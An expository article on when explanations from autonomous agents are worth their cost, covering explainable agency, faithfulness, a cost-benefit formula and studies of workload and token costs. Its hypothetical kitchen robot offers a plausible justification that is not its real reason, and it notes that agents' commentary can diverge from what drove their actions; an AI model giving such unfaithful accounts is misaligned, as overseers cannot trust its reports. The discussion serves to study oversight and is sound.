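# When explanations of an autonomous agent's behaviour are worth their cost

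## What it means for an agent to explain itself

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, household robots, drones that fly themselves under a distant supervisor, and software agents that book flights or repair code. An explanation here is information that a person receives about why such an agent acts, acted or will act in a particular way. The agent itself usually produces it, in speech or on a screen.

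Before the current wave of AI, some expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules, could show users their chain of inferences on request. In the 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched a programme on "explainable AI". According to Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, the programme focused at first on tasks such as classification and only later on decision making. Explaining agents has remained the smaller branch of the field, and Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, finds that most of the work still goes into explaining machine learning.

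*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives an example of what an agent may have to explain. A person in a kitchen tells a robot to clear the dirty cups off the table and put them in the dishwasher. The table is nearer, so the person expects the robot to start there. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens the door, because the door was closed and the robot cannot open it while holding anything. The person sees only the robot moving away from the cups. They cannot see its intent, meaning the goal and next steps it is pursuing, which are to open the door, come back for the cups and load them.

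### A prediction and a course of action

Unlike the robot, a program that sorts job adverts into IT jobs and all others maps one input to one output, y = f(x), so an explanation of its output can be a list of the words that weighed most. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier of this kind with software agents. An agent produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and observations (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), and success or failure depends on the whole sequence. A person asks which inputs drove the classifier's output, but asks why the agent took a particular action at that point, given the other actions open to it and everything it had seen and stored so far.

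A list of influential inputs would not help the person in the kitchen much. The closed dishwasher door would presumably come top, but it explains nothing about the cups unless the person knows that the robot plans to come back with its hands full. The reason for the robot's first step is what it will do last. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives a harder case from an electricity network. A planning program reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the supply within thermal limits at the evening peak, when the load would be too heavy for anyone to reconfigure the network.

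Fox and his co-authors also reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer to "why did you do that?", since the person asking already assumes that it did. People who ask for an explanation want knowledge that they think the system has and they lack.

Often the missing information concerns an alternative. Fox and colleagues list six questions that a planning system should be able to answer, and several involve an alternative, such as why the system didn't do something else, or why its way is cheaper or safer than the user's. Researchers call this alternative the foil. Chakraborti and colleagues treat even "why this plan?" as a comparison with every other plan.

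Winikoff shows how much shorter an explanation can be when the question names a foil, the alternative that did not happen. An imaginary agent wants coffee and can get it from the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a colleague's office, or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to why it fetched the card has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, the colleague, Ann, was not in her office, it preferred its own card to someone else's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two parts remain: it had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff sorts the parts into desires, beliefs and "valuings" (preferences between options), because people explain their own choices in those terms.

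The kitchen robot has a foil too. The person expects a five-step plan in which the robot goes to the table, picks up the cups, goes to the dishwasher, opens it and loads them. The robot instead goes to the dishwasher, opens it, goes to the table, picks up the cups, returns and loads them. That takes six steps, so the robot seems to the person to waste one. But the five-step plan fails because the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. The nearest plan that works has the robot put the cups down beside the dishwasher and pick them up again, which takes seven steps.

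Chakraborti et al. call this kind of explanation model reconciliation. The agent and the person each have a model of the task, and the agent's plan is the best one in its own model but looks poor in the person's. The explanation changes the person's model, ideally as little as possible, so that the plan is the best one there too. In the kitchen example, one fact about doors and hands is enough. A person who has the facts right but cannot follow a long calculation needs help with the reasoning instead. If the person's model and reasoning both already match the agent's, there is nothing to explain.

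Timing also separates the two cases. A classifier has finished by the time anyone reads its verdict, but the mistakes of an agent halfway through a plan may still be avoidable. Two of the six questions in *Explainable Planning* arise only at this stage: why the plan needs changing now, and why it does not need changing when the world looks different from what the person expected. While the robot is still on its way to the dishwasher, the person can call it back before it loads or drops a cup.

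### Explainable agency

The general ability got its name from Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They have in mind agents that make plans, carry them out over time and adapt them when something goes wrong. Their main example is a military robot that completes a mission and then takes part in a debriefing, where it gives a summary report and answers a supervisor's questions. They expect this to be far harder than explaining single choices as they come up, the way a system that recommends products might. They ask four things of the agent:

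- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, why it passed them over and what it expected from each.
- It can report what it did in more or less detail, as the occasion demands. "I loaded the cups" and a log of every grasp may cover the same five minutes.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. If the kitchen robot finds the dishwasher full of clean plates and starts stacking them in a cupboard, it should be able to account for that. On request it should also describe what it would have done in other situations.
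- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever the format of its internal data.

These demands affect how engineers build the agent. To answer questions later, it must record the options it weighs and the criteria it applies as it decides. The record must use concepts a person could understand, and the agent needs a way to find the part relevant to a question. A robot that stored only its movements could report that it went to the dishwasher first, but not what it had decided against.

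Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, later shortened the definition to say that a system has explainable agency if it can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities. Langley requires genuine insight into why the agent acted, rather than a plausible story constructed afterwards for a decision process nobody can read, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets do not qualify. Taken literally, this excludes software agents that run on large language models, however fluently they describe their own work.

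### Faithful explanations, justifications and traces

Researchers in language technology call the property that Langley insists on faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper imagines a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an account of how the program reached it. An account that is convincing but wrong may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on reasoning that never took place.

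Now suppose that the kitchen robot begins every job at the dishwasher because an engineer set that as its default route. When the person asks why it went there first, it replies that it cannot open the door with full hands. That is true, and it is a good reason for going there first, but it isn't why the robot did so. The robot has given a justification, an argument that a choice is right, which need not describe how the choice came about. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines the word in much the same way. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The person wanted the robot's counterpart of a motivating reason and got a normative one.

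A justification can also be faithful. Langley describes a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and who says afterwards that the friend's life mattered more than the traffic laws. This defends the choice and gives the real reason for it. Langley wants agents to be able to do the same, and calls this ability "justified agency".

Suppose the dishwasher door is already open the next evening. Anyone who believed the default-route robot's reply will expect it to go straight to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this kind of failure by defining a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs.

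Asking whether an explanation is faithful to how a system decides is a narrower test than asking whether it helps people with their work. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how an unfaithful explanation may be useful with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to show what its answer rests on. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because wrong answers would look odd, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation exists, since any explanation simplifies and so will differ somewhere from the process it describes. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is and in which cases.

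People mostly encounter software agents' explanations as a trace, the record of steps, reasons and results that an agent shows its user. In planning research, Fox and colleagues use "execution trace" to mean just a set of pairs, each an observation and an action. Current software agents produce much more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that their traces contain calls to other programs, with their inputs and results, a running commentary in ordinary language, and often a summary at the end. The display shown to users may list these steps or condense them, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes.

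Some parts of a trace are more reliable than others. The log of calls records what the agent did. The commentary is the agent's account of its reasoning, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it can differ from what drove the behaviour. They suggest linking each stated intention to the action and result that followed, and showing the user where they don't match.

### Who receives an explanation, and when

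The people who receive an agent's explanations differ in what they can use. The most obvious recipient is the user or supervisor, such as the commander of a military robot that has dropped a high-priority goal to pursue another. A person affected by the agent may never have given it an order, like the driver of a vehicle hit by a self-driving car that had no other way to avoid a jaywalker. A developer might want to know whether a kitchen robot's stored data still listed a door as closed after somebody had opened it. An investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of events after an accident. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, an account of a draft engineering standard on transparency, therefore consider an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder essential in autonomous systems.

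One explanation will rarely suit everyone. Rosenfeld and Richardson point out that an explanation a developer finds extremely helpful may be useless to a regular user. In security systems, an explanation meant for the designer is dangerous if an attacker obtains it.

An agent can also explain itself before, during or after a task, or at all three points. Before starting, the kitchen robot can announce that it will open the dishwasher and then fetch the cups, which gives the person a chance to reply that the dishwasher is broken. During the task, it can say "I'm opening the door first, because I can't do it with my hands full", which may stop someone from getting up to carry the cups themselves. If the person asks that night, the cups are already in the dishwasher, and the answer can only affect what they expect next time.

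The explanation cost is everything that the agent and the people around it give up to produce, deliver and absorb an explanation, including any delay. An explanation takes time to say and attention to hear, and the record behind it takes engineering work and sometimes a worse-performing design. As Winfield and colleagues put it, transparency "does not come for free". Some researchers therefore consider when an explanation is needed. Wang and colleagues have their robot speak only when its next action is likely to surprise, and Rosenfeld and Richardson sort systems by whether an explanation is critical, beneficial or no help.

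The robot loads the cups whether or not it speaks. Its sentence about the door might correct a person's false belief, keep them from interfering with a sound plan, or let them catch a bad one. It might also only fill a silence. Explaining takes effort in every case, so the question is what an explanation must change to be worth giving.

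## When an explanation adds little

Some agents don't need to explain their decisions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives three examples of programs that work without a person's help: those that choose adverts for web pages, those that sort post by postal code, and those that keep aircraft from colliding. It says an explanation is unnecessary if a bad result has no significant consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem so well, and checked the system so thoroughly in real use, that people trust its decisions even though it isn't perfect. Choosing adverts meets the first condition because a bad choice does almost no harm, but the aircraft system can meet only the second, because a failure could kill hundreds of people.

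Rosenfeld and Richardson rate the need for explanations as critical, beneficial or not helpful, depending on how a person and an agent share control. Explanations are critical in many systems that support a person's own task. For example, a search-and-rescue or diagnostic system may leave a life-or-death decision to a person, who has to judge whether to accept its advice. Explanations are beneficial where the system would perform just as well without them. Doctors might rely on a diagnostic program as a black box because of its excellent record, while medical researchers could still learn about a disease from the program's reasons.

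Rosenfeld and Richardson class explanations as "not helpful" in two opposite cases. The first is a robot that a person steers by remote control. The robot is an extension of that person, who doesn't need their own moves explained, and it hardly counts as an autonomous agent. The second is an agent with full control, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious.

An explanation adds little when the reason for an action is obvious. Nobody needs to hear why a self-driving car stopped at a red light. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to decisions by AI, some participants said they didn't need an explanation because the reason was obvious or they already knew it. An agent's full control over a task is not by itself a good reason to leave out explanations, because an agent that acts alone may also act for reasons nobody can see. *Not All Explanations are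 Created Equal* (2025) recommends that when an agent tackles an important problem by itself, it should give detailed explanations that the person overseeing it can act on. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Sundar, 2026) argues that users of such agents need less routine back-and-forth but more communication for oversight.

An explanation also adds little when nobody can act on it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) found that three conditions usually hold when society expects someone to explain a decision. The decision affected someone else, there is some reason to suspect a mistake, and knowing about the mistake would help somebody. If there is no recourse, they argue, nothing justifies the cost of the explanation. Their example is a gambler who wins at roulette. The casino can't get its money back, and knowing the gambler's reasons for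 the bet won't help the casino with future bets.

People may ask for an explanation even when it adds little. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) describe a user who keeps asking a forecasting agent why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help to reverse the outcome. The outcome depends on things the user can't control. They attribute the repeated questions to the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate how much one's own actions can influence.

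### One sum for all the conditions

None of these authors adds the conditions up, but a single sum can hold them all:

Net value of an explanation = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

- p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong.
- d is how much the explanation raises the chance that someone stops a wrong action.
- L is the loss that the wrong action would cause.
- f is how much the explanation raises the chance that someone stops a right action.
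- B is the loss from stopping a right action.
- c is the cost of producing and reading the explanation.

Suppose a software agent orders supplies for a small company and explains each purchase to a manager before making it. It picks the wrong item 2% of the time (p = 0.02). Reading the explanation makes the manager 30 percentage points more likely to catch a wrong order (d = 0.3), but also 1 percentage point more likely to cancel a right one (f = 0.01). Cancelling a right order wastes $50 of somebody's time (B), and each explanation costs $1 to produce and read (c).

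If a wrong order means a useless $5,000 machine part, the explanation saves 0.02 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $30 on average. Needless cancellations cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $50 = $0.49 and reading costs $1, so the net value is about $28.50. If a wrong order means a $20 box of the wrong pens, the explanation saves only $0.12 and the costs stay the same, so the net value is about −$1.37.

If 98 of every hundred orders are right, the explanations lead the manager to cancel 0.6 more wrong orders and 0.98 more right ones. This imbalance hardly matters for machine parts, but for pens even a free explanation would lose money.

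Each condition brings one or two of the terms closer to zero. The table uses the $5,000 part as its starting case and changes only what each condition affects.

| Condition | What changes | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None applies | nothing | +$28.50 |
| A mistake costs little | L falls to $20 | −$1.37 |
| The agent has a long, tested record | p falls from 2% to 0.01% | −$1.35 |
| A person controls every move | d and f fall to 0, because the person already knows why | −$1.00 |
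| The reason is obvious | d and f fall to 0, because the person would judge the same way without it | −$1.00 |
| Nobody can act | d and f fall to 0, because nobody can stop the action, right or wrong | −$1.00 |

The terms multiply, so the larger the possible loss, the lower the error rate must be before explanations stop being worthwhile. An error rate of 0.01% makes it pointless to explain a $5,000 order, but the same rate would justify spending nearly $150 to explain an action that could lose $5 million. The aircraft system's record is therefore not enough, on its own, to justify leaving out explanations. Better reasons are that the pilots have only seconds to respond, so d is tiny, and that a pilot who overrides a correct instruction may cause the crash the system exists to prevent, so B is as large as L.

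Doshi-Velez, Kortz and their colleagues make the same point about trade-offs without numbers. People demand an explanation for a serious injury that could be put right even when there is little evidence of a mistake, and for a minor harm when they strongly suspect one. In the ordering example, explaining the $5,000 part is worthwhile once the chance of error passes about 0.1%, whereas explaining the pens is worthwhile only above about 23%. The chance of error also depends on what the person has just seen. If a self-driving car suddenly swerves off an empty road, the chance that it made an error is no longer the manufacturer's average.

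The group illustrates the cost term with medical training. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, who don't have to explain theirs. Explaining every diagnosis might prevent some mistakes by experienced doctors, but they would see fewer patients. As doctors gain experience, p falls, and c rises because an hour of their time is worth more.

The term d is the hardest to guess. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges explanations by whether they improve the recipient's decisions. It points out that a person who cannot check an answer gains nothing from an explanation unless it carries information about whether the answer is right, such as the probability that it is. A manager who cannot tell one screw thread from another is no better at catching a wrong part after reading "this part has the right thread", but the reading still costs a dollar.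 If the sentence reassures the manager, d can be negative.

There is some evidence that explanations also make people doubt sound actions. Winikoff showed 104 people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations of what the system did, another saw shorter ones that covered a single alternative, and a third saw none. Neither kind of explanation raised trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, one from each system, people who read the full explanation were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation (p-values of about 0.01). Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complicated. The participants judged written scenarios and could not intervene, so the study does not show how often such doubt would lead someone to stop a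 good action.

### A game that was easier without hints

*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) directly tests whether the benefit of an explanation depends on how complicated the system is. It describes Busy Barracks, a computer game in which the player steers a military official across a grid while eight software agents head for their own destinations. The player has a sheet of rules for deconfliction, which means settling who gives way when two paths cross. The easy version has two rules: the higher rank goes first, but someone on a task goes before someone who isn't, whatever their ranks. The medium version has four rules, and the hard version has nine, which refer to six properties of the characters.

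The agents follow the rules perfectly. Four of the eight have right of way over the player, who has to work out which. Each player starts with 50 units of fuel and loses one per turn, one for every ten seconds that pass, and five per collision. The score is the fuel left at the end.

Thirty-five students and staff took part, 11 on the easy version and 12 each on the medium and hard versions. Each played once with only the rules and the characters' properties, and once with a hint naming the reasons that decided each conflict. The order varied. Scores were higher without hints on the easy version (p = 0.03) and higher with them on the hard version (p = 0.019). In interviews, 6 of the 11 players of the easy version said the hints were not useful. Five of the 12 on the medium version said they used them to check their own reasoning, and 9 of the 12 on the hard version said they mainly relied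 on them.

The finding that hints help more when a game has more rules is fairly solid for a study this small. The improvement was clearly larger on the hard version than on the easy one (p = 0.0004), and collisions showed the same pattern. The finding that hints harm people in a simple game is weaker, because it rests on 11 players and a one-sided test that treated the scores with and without hints as if they came from different people. Reading time may account for the loss, since fuel ran down as time passed, but Raymond and colleagues did not establish that.

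The game also shows that p should cover the chance that the person has misjudged the agent as well as the chance that the agent has chosen badly. The agents never erred, so if p covered only their mistakes, it would be zero and no hint would be worth giving. Hints were still worth giving on the hard version because players gave way when they didn't have to, or walked into an agent that had priority. With two rules to remember, most players could presumably judge correctly without hints.

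Bunt, Lount and Lauzon found a similar pattern in low-cost intelligent systems that people already used, such as those that suggest search terms as they type. Their paper, *Are Explanations Always Important* (2012), reports interviews with 21 people, who tended to expect that looking at an explanation would not be worthwhile and could sometimes understand the systems without one. Another 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

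Diaries are better evidence of how often people want explanations than a direct question would be. According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), people who are simply offered an explanation tend to accept because doing so seems to take no effort, whereas the diary keepers had other things to do. Still, Bunt and colleagues measured how often people wanted an explanation, not how often one would have helped. A person who never notices that a system has misled them won't write in a diary that they wanted to know why. The study also deliberately covered systems whose mistakes do little harm, so the 7% has no bearing on a system that can lose somebody $5,000. For low-stakes software, it does suggest putting the explanation behind a click, so that most people never spend time reading it.

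### When the risk only looks low

All of this assumes that somebody has a fair estimate of p and L, but people who see the same event can disagree widely about how much it needs explaining. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 18 people watched 38 short driving clips, imagined themselves as passengers in a self-driving car, and rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. The average rating for a clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22, and the standard deviation within a clip averaged 2.97. They agreed most about a sudden brake and least about a car that was gradually speeding up. Viewers who drove aggressively gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did.

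The sample is tiny and mostly students, and they rated the need for an explanation rather than the danger. But the disagreement is greatest in ordinary driving, where an engineer would be most inclined to enter a small L and omit the explanation. A nervous passenger may find the car's unexplained acceleration the worst part of the trip.

A system that needs no explaining to the public may still need explaining to its engineers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes this point about aircraft collision avoidance and about postal sorting, where an explanation can help to fix a bug or find a security hole. In the sum, d is zero for someone posting a letter but may be large for the engineer, so a judgement that no explanation is needed applies only to a particular reader.

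#### Small harms, many times over

*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021), which covers homes and other places full of automated devices, holds that the need for an explanation grows with the complexity and cost of an action and falls the more often the action happens. This is sensible when the concern is surprise, since few people want to hear every evening why the blinds closed. But repetition also multiplies the loss from a wrong rule. Suppose the ordering agent chose the pens by a fixed rule and will apply it to the next hundred orders. If the rule is wrong, the loss is $2,000 instead of $20. With the other numbers unchanged, explaining the rule once is worth about $10.50, whereas explaining all hundred orders separately would lose about $137.

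The losses may also be spread over many people. If a program overcharges 100 customers by $20 each, no customer has much reason to read an explanation of how it works, but an auditor who reads it once on behalf of them all can weigh that effort against the full $2,000. Similarly, if a program showed adverts for well-paid jobs mainly to men, each woman would lose little from any single page view.

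An explanation can also be useful later, which the sum leaves out because it treats each action alone. A manager who reads the reasons for the first ten orders may learn that the agent always picks the cheapest supplier, and then need to check only the orders where quality matters. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish trust based on predicting an agent from a slower kind based on understanding its goals, and early explanations can build either. Someone who wants to be able to do the job without the agent may also value the reasons for their own sake.

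#### Trust without tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition about trust requires that people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use. Rosenfeld and Richardson restate it as a decision that is "universally accepted and trusted", which omits the requirement for testing. The difference is large, since people can accept a system that nobody has tested.

Beretta and Rinzivillo describe users who see little point in reading a system's explanations because they believe it is generally reliable. Others have worked with an assistant for weeks and feel they know how it thinks, though they may have picked up only superficial patterns. Both groups will say they don't need an explanation.

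A few weeks of good experience proves little about an agent's reliability. If an agent has done a job n times without an error, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 50 error-free orders, the rate could still be as high as 6%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the level at which explaining an order for a $5,000 part stops being worthwhile, the manager would need about 3,000 error-free orders and would have to be sure that somebody had checked them all.

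Even 3,000 tests are evidence only about cases like those tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness in how people have specified the problem, which they distinguish from measurable uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list every scenario a self-driving car might meet, so nobody can calculate how often it will fail in the ones left out.

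A gap in the objective is even harder to find by testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a clinical program that optimises a patient's cholesterol without considering whether the patient will keep taking the drug. Its record could be perfect if tests measured only cholesterol in patients who follow instructions. A doctor who read that the program chose the drug only for its effect on cholesterol would see the problem at once. In such a case p is high, but the test results lead everyone to believe it is low.

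#### Losses that fall on someone else

Finally, the person who estimates the costs and benefits is often not the one who bears the loss. A bank that uses a program to decide on loans pays c for each explanation. If the program wrongly refuses a good applicant, the bank loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. The bank can honestly conclude that explanations aren't worth their cost, and the applicant can honestly disagree. Adding up everyone's losses would settle the calculation, but the bank has no particular reason to include the applicant's. Doshi-Velez and Kortz's group therefore treat distrust of the decision-maker as a ground for demanding an explanation even when the decision itself looks proper. Their example is company directors, who may be tempted to benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense.

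People who dispute a decision also need the reasons in order to appeal, and weighing costs against benefits captures this need badly. One American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Someone who thinks a refusal was unfair may have a claim to the reasons whether or not they stand to gain from them, and in some cases the law gives them one. Another participant saw a practical benefit even when the decision was sound, because the explanation may help the person realise that they have no reason to appeal.

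## What an explanation costs

The calculation in the last section set the cost of an explanation, c, at $1 for a purchase order. That single number combines costs that fall on different people at different times.

| Cost | How to measure it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the explanation | engineers' hours, computing time, dollars | design once, computation every time |
| Receiving it | reading time, ratings of mental effort, performance on a second task | whenever somebody reads it |
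| Delay to the action | seconds, or decisions per second | at every action that waits |
| Limits on the agent | accuracy lost compared with an agent free of the requirement | chosen once, felt at every action |
| Disclosure | usually a rough score of low, medium or high | rarely, but sometimes as one large loss |

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) lists seven categories, including two that the table leaves out. An organisation that gives a reason for one decision implicitly commits itself to applying the same rule later, even to cases the rule doesn't fit. Building in explanations can also delay a product's launch.

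### What language-model agents spend

Language model providers charge by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. In late 2026, the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was $20 per million tokens written and $4 per million tokens read, according to *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026). Rereading text that the provider has temporarily stored, or cached, costs only $0.20 per million tokens. A 300-token summary therefore costs 0.6 cents to write.

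Reading usually costs more than writing because the model rereads the whole history of the job at every step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At a typical step the model reread 119,000 tokens and wrote 214. An average request cost $1.01, and only 11% of the money went on writing.

The price of an explanation depends on when the agent writes it. At the end of a job, the model is reading the history anyway, and a summary adds 0.6 cents. If the user comes back later and asks why the agent did something, the model has to read the 119,000-token history again, which costs 2.4 cents from the cache or about 48 cents if the cache has expired. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses happened while the user was reading, thinking or typing. Putting explanations behind a click saves the reader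 time, but for an agent with a long history it costs more unless the agent writes them in advance.

Current models reason in text before they act. This reasoning is mainly a cost of choosing the action, so c includes only what the agent adds for a person's benefit. Reasoning made up 41% of the tokens that Codex wrote, which is roughly 5% of the bill if writing is about 11%. It was encrypted in the session logs, so the developers could not read it there. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic can show the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the settings.

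Researchers have not cleanly separated the two. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, traced one bug fix and found that writing dominated the cost of the first step, where the agent planned, and the last, where it summarised the fix. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, compared Claude Code and Codex with a bare program that gave the same models one tool and no instructions. Success rates on 100 tasks were similar, but the full products cost up to about twice as much. Many of their extra instructions concern the user's experience, such as how to lay out data on the screen. Extra tools also account for some of the difference, so the doubling does not measure the cost of explaining.

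Whether a firm notices these costs depends on how much it uses AI. In interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a banker whose firm used little AI said that running explanations had no major costs, while another at a larger operation said that managers watched the number of calls to the model. A third pointed to counterfactual explanations, which identify a change in the input that would have reversed the decision. Finding one for a large model takes a very expensive search.

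### What reading takes out of people

Reading the 225-word summary costs $1 if it takes a minute and the reader's time is worth $60 an hour. That is more than 150 times the cost of writing it, so almost all of c is the cost of the reader's time.

Reading an explanation takes mental effort as well as time. Researchers call the mental effort a task demands workload, and they measure it by how well people manage a second task, by signs such as heart rate and eye movements, or with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire of six ratings. Studies have found mixed results on whether explanations raise workload. Explanations add material to absorb, but they can also save people from hunting for information.

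Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat the choice of how much to explain as a problem of compression. Their explanations describe a reward function, the rule that scores each situation for an agent and so determines what it will try to do. Three quantities matter:

- X is the full description of a situation, such as a square's position on a grid.
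- Y is the reward there.
- Z is the simplified version that the person sees, which puts several situations into one group.

The information bottleneck method chooses the groups that maximise I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z). I(Y;Z) is the number of bits the group reveals about the reward, and I(X;Z), called complexity, is the number of bits it preserves about the original situation. The method discards detail about position and keeps what helps predict the reward. A larger β penalises complexity more and produces fewer, coarser groups.

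For example, a grid of four squares might have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 in the top row and −0.7 and −0.8 in the bottom row. A map with a different colour for each square has a complexity of 2 bits and loses nothing. A map with one colour per row or one colour per column has a complexity of 1 bit. A reader who guesses the average reward for each colour is wrong by 0.05 with the row map and by 0.8 with the column map. I(Y;Z), the information a map carries about the reward, is 1 bit for both two-colour maps, so it doesn't show which is more accurate. Sanneman and colleagues therefore use distortion, the average squared error of the best guess, which is 0.0025 for the rows and 0.64 for the columns.

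In the first experiment, 51 people saw coloured maps of five-by-five grids, each divided into between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by position, so that maps of equal complexity could differ in distortion. Each participant then ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the best path they could across it and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. On a grid with random rewards, higher distortion went with worse rankings (a correlation of −0.83, where −1 would be perfect) and worse paths (−0.68), and higher complexity went with more workload (0.53). On a grid where rewards fell off smoothly from one square, the link between distortion and rankings was even stronger (−0.97), but the link between complexity and workload was weak and could have been due to chance (0.23, p = 0.13).

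Forty-seven people completed the second experiment, which used colour chips whose reward depended on how blue they were. Greater distortion was still correlated with worse rankings (−0.47 and −0.40 for two versions of the reward), but not reliably with worse paths, perhaps because participants had to apply what they had learned from the colour chart to a separate grid. The correlations between complexity and workload were 0.24 and 0.18, and neither was significant alone. Pooling each experiment's data and allowing for differences between participants made the effect of complexity on workload significant in both experiments.

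The evidence is therefore much firmer for understanding than for workload, which measures the effort an explanation takes. The result for understanding is unsurprising, since people learn little about rewards from a map that leaves them out. The workload scores came from people with no time limit and nothing else to do, so they are weak evidence about a supervisor in the middle of a job. The method also needs the agent's true reward function, which is rarely available for an agent that runs on a language model. Still, the column map shows that a badly chosen explanation can be just as complex as a good one, so designers can reduce distortion without asking more of the reader, up to the limit the method calculates.

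### Delay to the action

Explaining an action before taking it causes a delay. According to *TacitVLA* (2026), robots that write out their reasoning before each movement make 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second, compared with 3 to 4 for the same design without the reasoning. The reasoning lengthens the time between decisions from about a third of a second to two or three seconds, which is too long if a cup is slipping.

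Much of that delay does not improve performance. *DIRECT* (2026) compared two versions of a planning model for robots, one with lengthy reasoning and one without. In 44% of cases, the version without it did as well or better and took less than 2% as long. *Fast ECoT* (2025) shortens the delay by having the robot reuse earlier reasoning and update it in the background while it moves.

Another approach is to have the agent choose an action first and explain it afterwards. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained driving and robot-arm models this way in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* These models did better than models that reasoned first or wrote no reasoning. Reasoning first helped weaker models but made no difference to stronger ones or made them worse. The two orders required different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

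When a model chooses first and explains afterwards, it is harder to know whether the explanation is faithful. Lin and colleagues took a model that reasoned before choosing and replaced its reasoning with wrong reasoning. Its navigation score fell from 72 to 12 out of 100, so its choices depended on the text. Text written after a choice cannot have produced it. It may still describe the choice accurately, but someone has to check that separately.

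The longest delay for a software agent is usually the wait for a person to respond. At the median speed in Zhu and colleagues' Codex data, a 300-token summary takes about five seconds to write. The median wait for a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. An agent that explains its plan and then waits for approval is likely to face similar delays.

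### Do understandable systems perform worse?

In the 2010s researchers often drew accuracy against understandability as a downward slope, with neural networks at the accurate end and small decision trees at the understandable end. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* attributes the trade-off largely to developers having built most algorithms only for accuracy. It gives money laundering as a case where the trade-off could do a lot of harm. By one estimate authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers, and the need for explanations is one reason banks hold back from using better detection systems.

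In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and readability was largely a myth. For records with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests, she held that simple models usually match complex ones once someone has prepared the data well. For example, a few readable rules predicted reoffending about as accurately as a commercial scoring system. That is a good reason to try a simple model first for loans or parole, but it doesn't help with agents that run on language models, because no readable model can do the same work. For those agents, researchers ask how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write answers that people can check.

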